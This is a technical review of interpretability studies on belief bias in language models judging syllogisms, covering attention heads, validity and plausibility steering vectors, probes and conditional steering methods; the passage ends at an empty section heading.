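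It was harder to make the model rely on its memory, as strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only to about 50%. The head's weights mostly promote words related to geography, and the same intervention failed on a dataset of facts about other subjects, where it produced more answers that matched neither the prompt nor the memorised fact. Yu and colleagues conclude that the head promotes knowledge of a particular domain rather than truth in general. If knowledge about pilots and knowledge about pets also depend on different heads, no small group of heads would cause belief bias on every subject.

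Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found a different way for a fact to win. Their prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small preferred the false answer, Google, to the true one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70% of all the opposition to the false answer from attention heads. (This 11.10 is in GPT-2 Small and is not the head with the same number in GPT-2 Medium's syllogism circuit.)

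Both heads attend to the false answer and lower its score, but they don't raise the score of the true one. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five increased the share of cases in which the true answer scored higher from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B increased it from 30% to 50%.

This makes it harder to find the heads that carry beliefs. A model can give the answer that agrees with world knowledge because a head that stores no information about the subject has suppressed the alternative. When knowledge seems to override the prompt, part of the cause may be the suppression of copied words, which is also how GPT-2 Medium completes a syllogism made of letters.

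The concentration in a few heads may not extend to newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the original paper's main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

A later experiment on Pythia-1B comes closer to what the override account predicts. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs and runs interpretability experiments. In this one, the model read that someone holds a false belief, then answered questions about either the fact or what the person believes. Zeroing three heads reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21 but raised accuracy on the belief questions to 1.00. Zeroing a different head, 4.1, reduced accuracy on the belief questions from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the factual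 questions was still 0.71. Removing random heads had little effect.

Here, removing one group of three heads does improve performance on the task they hinder, but not necessarily because the model reasons better about beliefs. It may just repeat the answer given in the prompt, which is always right when the question is about the person's belief and always wrong when it is about the fact.

### Why judging validity is harder to control

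In all these experiments, each source of information supports a different word. Memory supports "Warsaw" and the prompt supports "London", so a head can determine the outcome by raising or lowering the score of one word. Kim and colleagues' completion task is similar, since the model chooses between the predicate and the middle term.

A judgement of validity has the same two answers for every argument, and both form and plausibility affect the choice between them. A simple model of the decision shows why this matters. Let F be +1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one, and let P be +1 for a plausible conclusion and −1 for an implausible one. Suppose that the language model's preference for "valid" over "invalid" is

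$$d = b + fF + pP$$

where b is a general tendency to answer "valid", and f and p are the weights of form and plausibility. Take invented values of b = 0, f = 1 and p = 2, so that a correct signal from form exists but plausibility outweighs it. A valid argument with an implausible conclusion then gets a score of −1, and an invalid one with a plausible conclusion gets +1. Both answers are wrong.

If scaling a head adds 1.5 to every score, the valid but implausible argument rises to +0.5 and is now classified correctly, while the invalid but plausible one rises to +2.5 and is still misclassified. If the four combinations of validity and plausibility are equally common, accuracy increases from 50% to 75%, but only because the model answers "valid" more often, and plausibility influences the scores as much as before.

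To correct both kinds of conflict item, an intervention has to reduce p or increase f until form outweighs plausibility. It has to change how the model responds to a property of the argument, not just how much the model favours a particular word. If the entanglement account is right, it may be impossible to change one weight without changing the other.

### Reducing attention to a false claim

Researchers can also reduce the influence of content without identifying particular heads. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but models often said no when X was false, apparently because they checked whether X was true instead of answering the question.

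The researchers subtracted a constant from the attention scores for the words of the claim, in every head and layer, while the model wrote its answer. The best constant for Llama 3.1 8B was 2, which cuts each word's weight relative to the rest of the text to about 14% of its original value. Accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. When the question was whether X is true, accuracy fell by only about one point, so the model hadn't just become more likely to say yes.

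Qwen 3.5 9B gained only about one point. Among the other eight models, Llama 3.2 3B lost 2.4 points and the rest changed by about one point or less. Several of these models were already above 90% and had little room to improve, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B stayed at about 64%.

Telling the models that their job was not to check facts worked much better than reducing attention to the claim, which was mostly ineffective. The instruction raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", so the models could do the task. As with the capital cities, though, the correct answer didn't require an inference from premises.

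### The comparison with people

The idea that knowledge and logic compete inside a model resembles dual-process theories of human reasoning. These theories distinguish fast, automatic thinking, which relies on associations and beliefs, from slow, deliberate thinking, which depends on working memory and can follow an argument's form. In one version, the fast process produces an answer and the slow one sometimes checks and corrects it. In another, both processes start together and compete when their answers differ.

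The first version could explain the human results on syllogisms. People may accept a believable conclusion without much thought, but examine the argument when the conclusion is unbelievable. Belief would then affect judgments of invalid arguments most. This pattern appears in people but not in Qwen2.5-32B, so the model's bias lacks this sign of selective checking.

Attention heads are a poor match for the two processes. A transformer runs every head on every token, and a head that tracks structure takes no more time or computation than one that tracks content. Later layers can correct earlier ones, and Studdiford and Lupyan found that abstraction-sensitive heads tend to come later, but this order may arise because a model needs to process what the words refer to before it can process the relations between them. Writing out a chain of thought is a closer counterpart to deliberation, because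 it adds computation and reduced belief bias in the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested.

The second version, in which the two processes run in parallel, is easier to compare with a network. It would gain support if removing one group of heads made a model rely less on plausibility when judging syllogisms, and removing another group made it rely less on form. None of the experiments on everyday questions, conflicting facts or stated beliefs shows this.

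Studdiford and Lupyan attribute the errors of both people and models to pattern matching. They point out that participants tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, which makes lapses of attention an unlikely explanation. But dual-process theories also predict consistent errors, since a fast process that relies on the same associations should give the same wrong answer each time. The head experiments cannot show which explanation is right for people, because they alter only the model's mechanism. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it could reproduce human errors without sharing the process that causes them.

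## Does the model keep validity separate from plausibility?

Sorting attention heads by their response to content and form assumes that a model represents the two separately. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that it does so only in part. In their experiments, the direction in activation space that makes a model answer "valid" resembled the one that makes it answer "true", and adding either could change both kinds of answer. This is the best evidence that the two are entangled. But most of it comes from late layers, where the model is about to answer, and the answers "valid" and "true" may have something in common even if the model worked them out separately.

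### Building the two vectors

Ten models performed two tasks. In one, they read a syllogism and answered "valid" or "invalid". In the other, they read a single statement, such as "All evergreens are pines", and classified it as true or false in the real world. The 1,056 statements were conclusions from the dataset that the syllogisms came from. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5, four of Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

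At each layer l, the validity vector is the difference between the average last-token activations for the two answers:

$$v^{l}_{\text{validity}} = \mu^{l}_{\text{"valid"}} - \mu^{l}_{\text{"invalid"}}$$

The plausibility vector is the same difference, but between the "true" and "false" groups. Bertolazzi and colleagues defined the groups by the model's answers, correct or not, to capture the model's own judgements.

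To find out whether a vector controls the answer, they steered against the model's original choice. They added the vector where the model had answered "invalid" and subtracted it where the model had answered "valid". Steering power is the share of answers that flip:

$$SP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}'_i \neq \hat{y}_i\right]$$

where ŷ is the original answer and ŷ′ the one after steering. A value of 1 means that every answer changed, including the correct ones, so steering power measures control over the output and not better reasoning. In Qwen2.5-32B, both vectors had a steering power near 0 in early layers and near 1 in late ones, with and without chain of thought. The other models showed the same pattern.

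### How similar the vectors are

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in a model's activation space are nearly always close to perpendicular because the space has thousands of dimensions. The cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors averaged about 0.5 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, far too high to be chance.

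The researchers compared the validity vector with two more vectors. One came from a task with the same vocabulary, in which the model said whether one term was broader or narrower than another. Its cosine similarity to the validity vector was only 0.10 to 0.13. The other came from judging whether requests were harmful or harmless, and its cosine similarity was slightly negative.

A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, and only 36% of either vector's squared length lies along the other. The measurements are therefore consistent with a partial overlap, which is also how Bertolazzi and colleagues explain the bias. They suspect that it comes from the training data, because valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises and so rarely have false conclusions.

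Models whose validity and plausibility vectors were more alike also tended to be more biased. The researchers compared the cosine in highly steerable layers with the bias score for 57 combinations of model and prompt, covering all ten models with and without chain of thought. A mixed-effects regression, which allows for repeated measurements of the same model, gave a coefficient of 0.557 (p = 0.017). Each 0.1 increase in the cosine went with about 5.6 more points of bias (95% confidence interval: 1 to 10 points). The estimate is imprecise, and the ten models come from only three families.

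Chain of thought fits this explanation less well. It lowered the bias score by about 19 points at a given level of similarity but did not significantly change the similarity itself. Similar vectors are therefore not enough to produce a large bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave the effect of chain of thought for future work.

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) proposes that content effects come from competition between two strategies, with quick answers relying mostly on prior knowledge and answers after enough reasoning relying mostly on the context. It examines transitive inference, in which a model must combine comparisons such as "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C". When the prompt reversed a real order, such as that of US states by population, Qwen3-32B became more accurate with reasoning, and it needed more reasoning for items further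 apart in the order. Competition explains this pattern more naturally than a fixed overlap does, but the behaviour alone doesn't show how the model represents prior knowledge or the context.

### Biased answers can make the vectors similar

The bias may also cause part of the similarity. The researchers grouped syllogisms by the model's answers, so a biased model's "valid" group contains more plausible conclusions than its "invalid" group, and the validity vector includes this difference in plausibility.

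We can estimate the size of this effect from the published accuracies. Without chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B called 169 of the 384 test syllogisms valid. About 67% of these had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid, a difference of 0.30. Of the syllogisms it called valid, 76% actually were, compared with 16% of those it called invalid, a difference of 0.60.

Now suppose that the model represents validity and plausibility along perpendicular directions of equal strength, so that the two are not entangled at all. If the syllogisms behind the vector had the same proportions, its cosine with the plausibility direction would be

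$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.60^2 + 0.30^2}} \approx 0.45$$

This rough calculation, which Bertolazzi and colleagues do not make, assumes equal strengths. But it shows that biased answers alone could produce a cosine not far below the measured ones. A more biased model would also get a higher cosine, so the regression could partly reflect bias raising similarity rather than similarity raising bias.

The same calculation cannot explain why the vectors are similar with chain of thought. Qwen3-14B is then almost unbiased, and the predicted cosine is slightly below zero, but the measured cosine was still around 0.5 or higher.

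Researchers could remove the effect of biased answers by grouping the syllogisms by their actual validity and giving plausible and implausible conclusions equal weight:

$$v_{\text{balanced}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{v^+p^+} - \mu_{v^-p^+}) + (\mu_{v^+p^-} - \mu_{v^-p^-})\right]$$

Here v and p stand for validity and plausibility, and the signs show whether the argument has each property. Each difference compares valid and invalid arguments with equally plausible conclusions, so plausibility cancels out. If the balanced vectors still predicted which models are more biased, the regression would be much stronger evidence for entanglement.

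### Cross-steering and the shared answer

If entanglement affects the model's judgements, steering with one vector should also change answers on the other task. Bertolazzi and colleagues added or subtracted the plausibility vector while the models judged syllogisms, and the validity vector while they judged single statements. In some late layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, each vector flipped a large share of the answers on the other task, with and without chain of thought. Qwen3-14B, the less biased of the two, had fewer such layers. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer with a cross-steering power above 0.75, while Qwen3-4B reached about 0.5.

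Cross-steering shows that the overlap between the two vectors can change the output, but not what the overlap represents. "Valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers, so each vector might contain a general direction for affirmative replies. Adding that direction would favour "valid" in one task and "true" in the other, even if the model computed validity and plausibility separately. A shared affirmative direction would also explain why the vectors are still similar when chain of thought has removed most of the bias.

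The two control tasks do not rule this out. They show that binary tasks, or tasks with the same vocabulary, do not automatically produce similar vectors. But neither "hypernym" (a broader term) nor "harmless", which describes a request, affirms a statement. A better control would be a yes-or-no question unrelated to logic or truth, such as whether a word appeared in a list. If the vector for "yes" resembled the validity vector as closely as the plausibility vector does, the similarity between validity and plausibility would probably come from the yes-or-no answer.

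Another useful check would be to ask the model whether an argument is flawed, so that "yes" means it is invalid. A vector for affirmative answers would then point towards invalid arguments, while a vector for validity would still point towards valid ones.

Late layers can contain directions that mainly control which answer the model outputs, as Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, found in Qwen3-8B. They prompted the model to answer 1 if an argument was valid and 2 if it was not. At the last layer they analysed, they removed the two directions that best preserved these judgements, then gave the model factual questions with two options. Accuracy fell to 0% when the options were labelled 1 and 2 but did not fall when they were labelled A and B, which suggests that the directions at that layer controlled the choice between the two digits for factual questions as well as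 validity judgements.

The contrast was weaker in Gemma 4 12B, where removing the corresponding directions reduced accuracy with every format. These results are a reason to test whether "valid" and "true" share an answer direction before treating similar late-layer vectors as similar concepts, although neither result shows that they share one.

### The debiasing vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with a vector that separates the two tasks. They averaged the activations over all the syllogisms, whatever the model answered, and subtracted the average over all the single statements:

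$$\mu^{l}_{V-P} = \mu^{l}_{V} - \mu^{l}_{P}$$

They multiplied this vector by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged syllogisms without chain of thought. The table gives the bias score in percentage points and the other results in per cent.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 43 | Qwen3-14B, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6 → 82.2 | 86.5 → 96.7 |
| Bias score | 34.8 → 7.2 | 21.3 → 4.3 |
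| Accuracy where validity and plausibility agree | 99 → 86 | 97 → 99 |
| Accuracy on conflict items | 64 → 79 | 76 → 95 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on agreeing and conflict items, and the bias score is the difference between them, assuming the researchers calculated accuracy the same way before and after steering.

Bias fell in both models, but for different reasons. In Qwen2.5-32B, nearly half of the drop came from new errors on items where validity and plausibility agree. A bias score close to zero can therefore hide a loss of accuracy on these easier items. Qwen3-14B became much more accurate on items where validity and plausibility conflict, without losing accuracy on the others.

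That second result counts against a strong version of the entanglement account. The researchers added the same vector to every syllogism, so it contained no information about whether a particular argument was valid. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on conflict items still rose from 76% to 95%, so the model must already have had the information needed to classify many of the arguments it had got wrong.

The vector may work like a stronger instruction to judge validity instead of truth. The difference between the two averages includes everything that distinguishes the prompts, such as the presence of premises and the words "valid" and "invalid". The vector could also make the model more willing to answer "valid". Most of Qwen3-14B's errors were rejections of valid arguments with implausible conclusions, so this could correct many of them without reducing the influence of plausibility.

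The figures for Qwen3-14B need confirmation. Its steered accuracy, 96.70%, is identical to its chain-of-thought accuracy in the paper's main table, but the appendix gives the chain-of-thought accuracy as 98.47%. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error. Bertolazzi and colleagues also chose the layer by how well steering worked there, and they do not describe using a separate set of syllogisms for that choice, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

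### Evidence from the middle layers

Probes can detect validity and plausibility before a model's final layers. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on several models of up to 9 billion parameters, using valid and invalid syllogisms with both plausible and implausible content. The probes detected both properties best in the third quarter of the layers, or roughly layers 17 to 24 in a 32-layer model.

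Probes for validity and plausibility can reach their best accuracy at the same layer while using perpendicular directions, because a layer can represent many properties at once. The layers where accuracy peaks are still the place to look for entanglement, since comparing the two directions is not very informative at layers where one of the properties isn't yet readable.

A successful probe for validity does not show that the model uses that information, since the probe can learn any pattern that predicts the label. For example, it might learn which combinations of "all", "some" and "no" go with valid arguments in the dataset. The activations must contain those words in some form, but the later layers may never combine them into a judgement of validity.

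Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, found a case where validity could be read from a model's activations but did not control its answer. A probe separated valid from fallacious conclusions with 82% accuracy at the best point in the network. But moving the activations of Qwen3-8B or Llama 2 7B along the direction that separated the two kinds of conclusion had about the same effect as moving them equally far in a random direction.

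The example illustrates the general problem, but it is a weaker test of validity. GPT-4o-mini wrote the valid conclusions, while the fallacious ones came from an existing dataset, so the probe may have detected a difference in style. When another model checked a sample, it classified only 28% of the supposedly valid conclusions as strictly valid.

Kean and Boix-Adsera went beyond probing and looked for directions that the model needs. They searched for the smallest set that preserved its answers when they removed everything else at a given layer. Two directions were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and one was enough at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma 4 12B. Removing only these directions cut average accuracy on simple arguments, such as those of the form "if P then Q", from 99% to 51%, about chance. It had little effect on factual knowledge, memory for words or multiplication.

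Most of the other tasks also used the answers 1 and 2, so the removal did more than block a pair of labels. This is good evidence that logical judgements in some models depend on a compact signal in the middle layers that factual recall hardly uses. But the arguments were about things like whether a cool desk is pink, so no prior belief could interfere with the logic. A direct test of entanglement would be to remove the same directions and ask the model whether a statement such as "some dogs are cats" is true. If it could still answer correctly, its judgements of truth would not depend on the signal it uses for logic.

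### Measurements that would settle the question

On present evidence, the model's validity and plausibility signals overlap near the output, at least partly because of how the model answers. The evidence that earlier layers lack a separate validity signal is much weaker. The two signals could be separate there and merge only when the model forms its answer, and the third quarter of the layers is the best place to check for this.

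| Measurement in the third quarter of the layers | If entangled from the start | If separate until the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between balanced validity and plausibility vectors, both taken from syllogisms | Already high | Near zero, rising in later layers |
| Validity probe on conflict items that the model gets wrong | Usually fails | Usually succeeds |
| Accuracy after removing the plausibility direction | Falls, even on syllogisms made of letters | Rises on conflict items and is otherwise stable |

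A comparison of the validity and plausibility vectors should derive both from syllogisms. The published plausibility vector comes from statements without premises, so it reflects how a model represents truth when the task is to judge truth. The model may represent a conclusion's plausibility differently when the task is to judge an argument.

The test on misjudged items bears most directly on belief bias. Researchers would have to train the probe on equal numbers of items from all four combinations of validity and plausibility, since a probe trained only on items where the two agree could use plausibility alone. They would also have to test it on argument forms absent from training, to make sure it had learned more than a list of valid patterns. Valentino and colleagues do not report probing results separately for the items that a model got wrong.

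Cho and Kweon tried a version of the removal test on 40 syllogisms. Removing a believability direction raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 97.5% to 100%, a difference of one syllogism. The removal did not visibly harm the model's validity judgements, as one would expect if validity and believability had separate directions, but the model had almost no errors to correct.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a test similar to the probe test, using written solutions that reach a right answer through invalid reasoning. As the models evaluated such a solution step by step, their internal representation of the reasoning's validity drifted towards the correctness of the final answer. If belief bias works in the same way, a model could represent a syllogism's validity correctly at first and lose that representation before it answers. However, the drift took place over a chain of thought,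 and the competing influence was a correct answer instead of a plausible conclusion. It is still unknown whether the same drift happens between the layers of a model that has to judge a syllogism without a chain of thought.

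## How far does steering reduce belief bias?

Bertolazzi and colleagues' debiasing vector reduced belief bias in two models but caused new errors on easy items in one of them. Valentino and colleagues tested steering on eight smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It reduced the measured bias in six of them and raised accuracy in five. These results are hard to interpret because the measure of bias also goes up when a model simply prefers to answer "valid" or "invalid". Steering can correct that preference without making the model better at logic.

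### The syllogisms and the steering vector

Valentino and colleagues published the study at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2026. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms by filling standard argument forms with nouns from WordNet, a database that records which categories fall within others. The syllogisms cover all four combinations of validity and plausibility. One valid but implausible argument starts from "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" and concludes that some apples are institutions. One invalid but plausible argument starts from "all apples are edible fruits" and "all apples are fruits" and concludes that all edible fruits are fruits.

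In the published examples, the implausible arguments also have false premises, so a model could be reacting to the premises instead of the conclusion. Evans and colleagues faced the same confound in their work with people.

The researchers used 2,400 syllogisms to build a steering vector for each model and another 2,400 to test it. They ran the model on the first set, recorded its activations at the last token, and sorted them by whether the answer was correct. With N pairs of a correct case a⁺ and a wrong case a⁻, the vector is

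$$\Delta\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right) = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

where μ is the average activation of each group. Bertolazzi and colleagues had grouped activations by what the model answered, whereas this vector groups them by whether the answer was right. When the model reads a new argument x, the researchers change its activation φ(x) to

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = \phi(x) + \alpha\,\Delta\phi$$

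The coefficient α sets the strength and direction of the change. At α = 1 the activation moves by the full distance between the two averages, and at α = −1 it moves equally far the other way. Valentino and colleagues tried values from −3 to 3 and intervened in the third quarter of the layers, where their probes had detected validity best.

### What the content-effect score measures

The content-effect score has two halves. The cross-plausibility half compares accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments. The intra-plausibility half compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible. If A is the accuracy on one kind of argument, with the first sign standing for validity and the second for plausibility, the score is

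$$CE = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{|A_{++}-A_{+-}| + |A_{-+}-A_{--}|}{2} + \frac{|A_{++}-A_{-+}| + |A_{+-}-A_{--}|}{2}\right]$$

This formula follows the definition SemEval published for Task 11, whose organisers include Valentino. The steering paper describes the first half a little differently, as a difference in "overall accuracy", which suggests pooling valid and invalid arguments. Ordinary belief bias would then largely cancel out, because plausibility raises accuracy on valid arguments and lowers it on invalid ones. With equal numbers of each kind, pooling would also make scores above 50 impossible, and one of the published scores is 65.12. The researchers therefore probably used the formula above.

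The second half has little to do with content. A preference for one answer is enough to raise it, as with the gaps that Poddar and colleagues measured. A program that always answered "valid" would have a content effect of 50. According to the SemEval page, this half measures bias towards one of the two labels.

As a result, different models can get the same score. Before steering, Llama 3.2 1B had an accuracy of 58.17% and a content effect of 44.04. A model with pure belief bias would have those figures if it got 80% of the agreeing items and 36% of the conflict items right. A model that ignored plausibility could come close to them by getting every invalid argument right but only 16% of the valid ones, which gives an accuracy of 58% and a content effect of 42.

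A model that ignores plausibility can still show a content effect if it prefers one label, but that effect cannot exceed 100 minus its accuracy. Before steering, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B were well above this limit, so plausibility must have affected their answers. Llama 3.2 1B was only about 2 points above it. After steering, all the models were below the limit, so the content effect alone doesn't show whether plausibility still affected their answers.

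### Steering with a fixed coefficient

The table shows results for prompts without worked examples. Each model's steering coefficient is the one that gave it the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect.

| Model | Best α | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.9 | 58.17 → 73.56 | 44.04 → 6.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 77.79 | 17.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 78.27 → 85.10 | 30.77 → 14.04 |
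| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 | 73.27 → 74.13 | 32.43 → 20.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6 | 85.00 → 83.27 | 8.46 → 1.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.3 | 75.67 → 77.79 | 14.42 → 12.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0 | 85.29 | 7.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.5 | 88.85 → 89.90 | 5.39 → 0.96 |

Llama 3.2 1B improved most, gaining 15 points of accuracy while its content effect almost disappeared. Llama 3.1 8B also improved clearly on both measures. Gemma 2 9B became less biased but slightly less accurate. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no coefficient gave a better ratio than leaving the model unsteered. Valentino and colleagues do not describe a separate set of syllogisms for choosing α, so the best results may be somewhat inflated.

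Steering usually worked better than adding four worked examples to the prompt. The examples lowered accuracy in six of the eight models, most sharply in Llama 3.1 8B, which fell to 40.58%. Guessing would give 50%, so that model may often have failed to produce a recognisable answer.

Steering also remained effective when the wording of the instructions changed. The researchers built the vectors with one prompt and tested them with paraphrases written by GPT-4.5. The best coefficient varied somewhat.

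### Why the sign of the coefficient matters

Two of the models in the table did best with a negative coefficient, even though the vector points from wrong answers towards correct ones and subtracting it should therefore lower accuracy. A possible explanation comes from the models that had not responded to steering. Valentino and colleagues found that in these models, a negative coefficient generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, while a positive one raised it on invalid arguments. This would happen if the vector mainly changed how likely the model was to answer "valid".

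A vector built from correct and wrong answers can easily pick up a tendency to favour one answer. Suppose a model is given 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments, and accepts all the valid ones and 60 of the invalid ones. All its wrong answers are then "valid", while its correct answers are 100 "valid" and 40 "invalid". The difference between the two groups' average activations reflects this imbalance as well as anything that distinguishes good reasoning from bad. It also reflects differences between the arguments, since all the wrong answers concern invalid ones. The answer the vector favours can therefore depend on the model's errors and on what its activations encode most strongly.

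### Willingness to say "valid" and ability to tell the difference

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates these two things. It assumes that each argument produces some amount of evidence for validity. Valid arguments produce more on average, but the two distributions overlap. The person or model answers "valid" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. If H is the share of valid arguments accepted and F is the share of invalid arguments accepted, then

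$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes valid from invalid arguments. The second, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the model favours neither answer and negative when it is too ready to say "valid".

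The table shows an invented model that ignores plausibility, along with two ways of changing it.

| | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Accuracy | d′ | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.3% | 50.0% | 71.7% | 1.5 | 21.7 |
| Higher threshold | 77.3% | 22.7% | 77.3% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Better discrimination | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 3.0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold for calling an argument valid improves accuracy by almost 6 points and removes the content effect, but the model gets no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. It judges more invalid arguments correctly but fewer valid ones. Better discrimination raises accuracy on invalid arguments without lowering it on valid ones.

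A change in the threshold for accepting arguments could account for nearly all of Llama 3.2 1B's improvement. Its best steering coefficient was negative, which usually helps on valid arguments, so the model had probably been rejecting too many of them. Suppose it accepted 18% of valid arguments and 1.5% of invalid ones, regardless of plausibility. Its accuracy would be 58% and its content effect about 40. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would raise accuracy to about 73% and reduce the content effect to zero, with no change in d′. The published results after steering are close, with 73.56% accuracy and a content effect of 6.35. The 18% and 1.5% are invented to fit the overall accuracy, and the match doesn't show that this is what happened. Calculating d′ separately for plausible and implausible arguments, before and after steering, would show how much of the gain came from better discrimination.

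Belief bias may arise partly because believability changes the threshold for answering "valid". Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, argued that this is the main explanation in people. They held that a believable conclusion makes people readier to answer "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. On this account, a biased model has a lower threshold for plausible arguments than for implausible ones. A steering vector that moves both thresholds equally can't remove this bias, because the gap between them stays the same.

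### Conditional steering

If a negative coefficient helps on valid arguments and a positive one helps on invalid arguments, it makes sense to choose the sign separately for each argument. Valentino and colleagues did this in two ways.

The first adapts conditional activation steering (CAST), a method that normally decides whether to steer at all. Their version decides the direction instead:

1. Average the model's activations over the valid arguments in the training set, and do the same for the invalid ones.
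2. When a new argument arrives, measure how closely its activation aligns with each average, using cosine similarity.
3. If it is more similar to the valid average, add −αΔφ. Otherwise, add +αΔφ.

An average can hide a lot of variation. Valid arguments of different forms may lie in different regions of the activation space, and their average may not resemble any of them. The second method, K-CAST, therefore keeps every training example:

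1. Store the activation of each training argument together with its label, +1 for valid and −1 for invalid.
2. Find the k stored activations that are most similar to that of the new argument.
3. Let these neighbours vote, and call the majority label ŷ.
4. Steer according to that label:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = \phi(x) - \hat{y}\,\alpha\,\Delta\phi$$

For example, if four of the five voting neighbours are valid, ŷ is +1 and the model receives the negative coefficient. The researchers tested both methods on the two models that had not responded to a fixed coefficient.

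| | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Content effect | Qwen 2.5 3B: accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.79% | 17.50 | 85.29% | 7.12 |
| CAST | 81.04% | 15.74 | 85.86% | 4.42 |
| K-CAST | 92.60% | 4.04 | 85.28% | 5.19 |

K-CAST raised Llama's accuracy by almost 15 points, the largest gain from conditional steering. On Qwen, it reduced bias but hardly improved accuracy, and the simpler method worked slightly better. Only one model therefore showed the large accuracy gain. At 92.60% accuracy, the steered Llama system distinguishes valid from invalid arguments much better than before. However, the neighbours' vote that controls the steering is already a guess at the correct label, so this classifier may be supplying the answer.

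Later studies had mixed results with similar methods. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether an argument was valid, then moved the activation towards the average for correctly answered arguments with the predicted label. They trained the method on English and tested it in nine other languages. Average accuracy in those languages rose from 65.27% to 83.43% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 57.62% to 77.00% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Mistral 7B it rose from 60.12% to 71.62%, but the ratio of accuracy to content effect got worse, so the answers became more accurate without becoming less biased.

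Cho and Kweon found that contrastive steering with a conditional gate failed on a different task, identifying fallacies, and worked on their own set of syllogisms only under narrow conditions. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains small networks called Abstractors to predict a suitable target activation for each input.

### Side effects on other tasks

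Steering is only useful if it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Valentino and colleagues tested this in three models with fixed coefficients, starting with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. On 2,000 texts in each of three languages, perplexity rose by 2% to 3% in Llama 3.2 1B and by about 4% in Qwen 2.5 7B. It rose more in Gemma 2 9B, by about 9% in English and German and 12% in Chinese.

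They also tried two other reasoning tests. ProntoQA requires deductions from several premises about an artificial world. Rulebreakers tests whether a model detects when a formally derived conclusion conflicts with what a reader would find factually reasonable.

| Model | ProntoQA accuracy (%) | Rulebreakers accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 → 53.6 | 40.2 → 38.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2 → 52.2 | 92.0 → 85.6 |
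| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6 → 56.4 | 88.2 → 88.2 |

On ProntoQA, another test of deductive reasoning, two models gained slightly, but both had started near the 50% expected from guessing. The third, Gemma, lost 10 points. If the steering vectors had strengthened a general ability to follow logical form, all three models should have improved.

A model that had learned to ignore content might do worse on Rulebreakers simply because that test rewards letting factual knowledge limit formal inference. But Gemma got worse on all the tests, including plain text prediction, which suggests more general damage. Gemma also had the second-largest absolute gain in the ratio, after Qwen 2.5 7B, so a good ratio on syllogisms is weak evidence that steering has few side effects.

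### Why the ratio breaks down near zero

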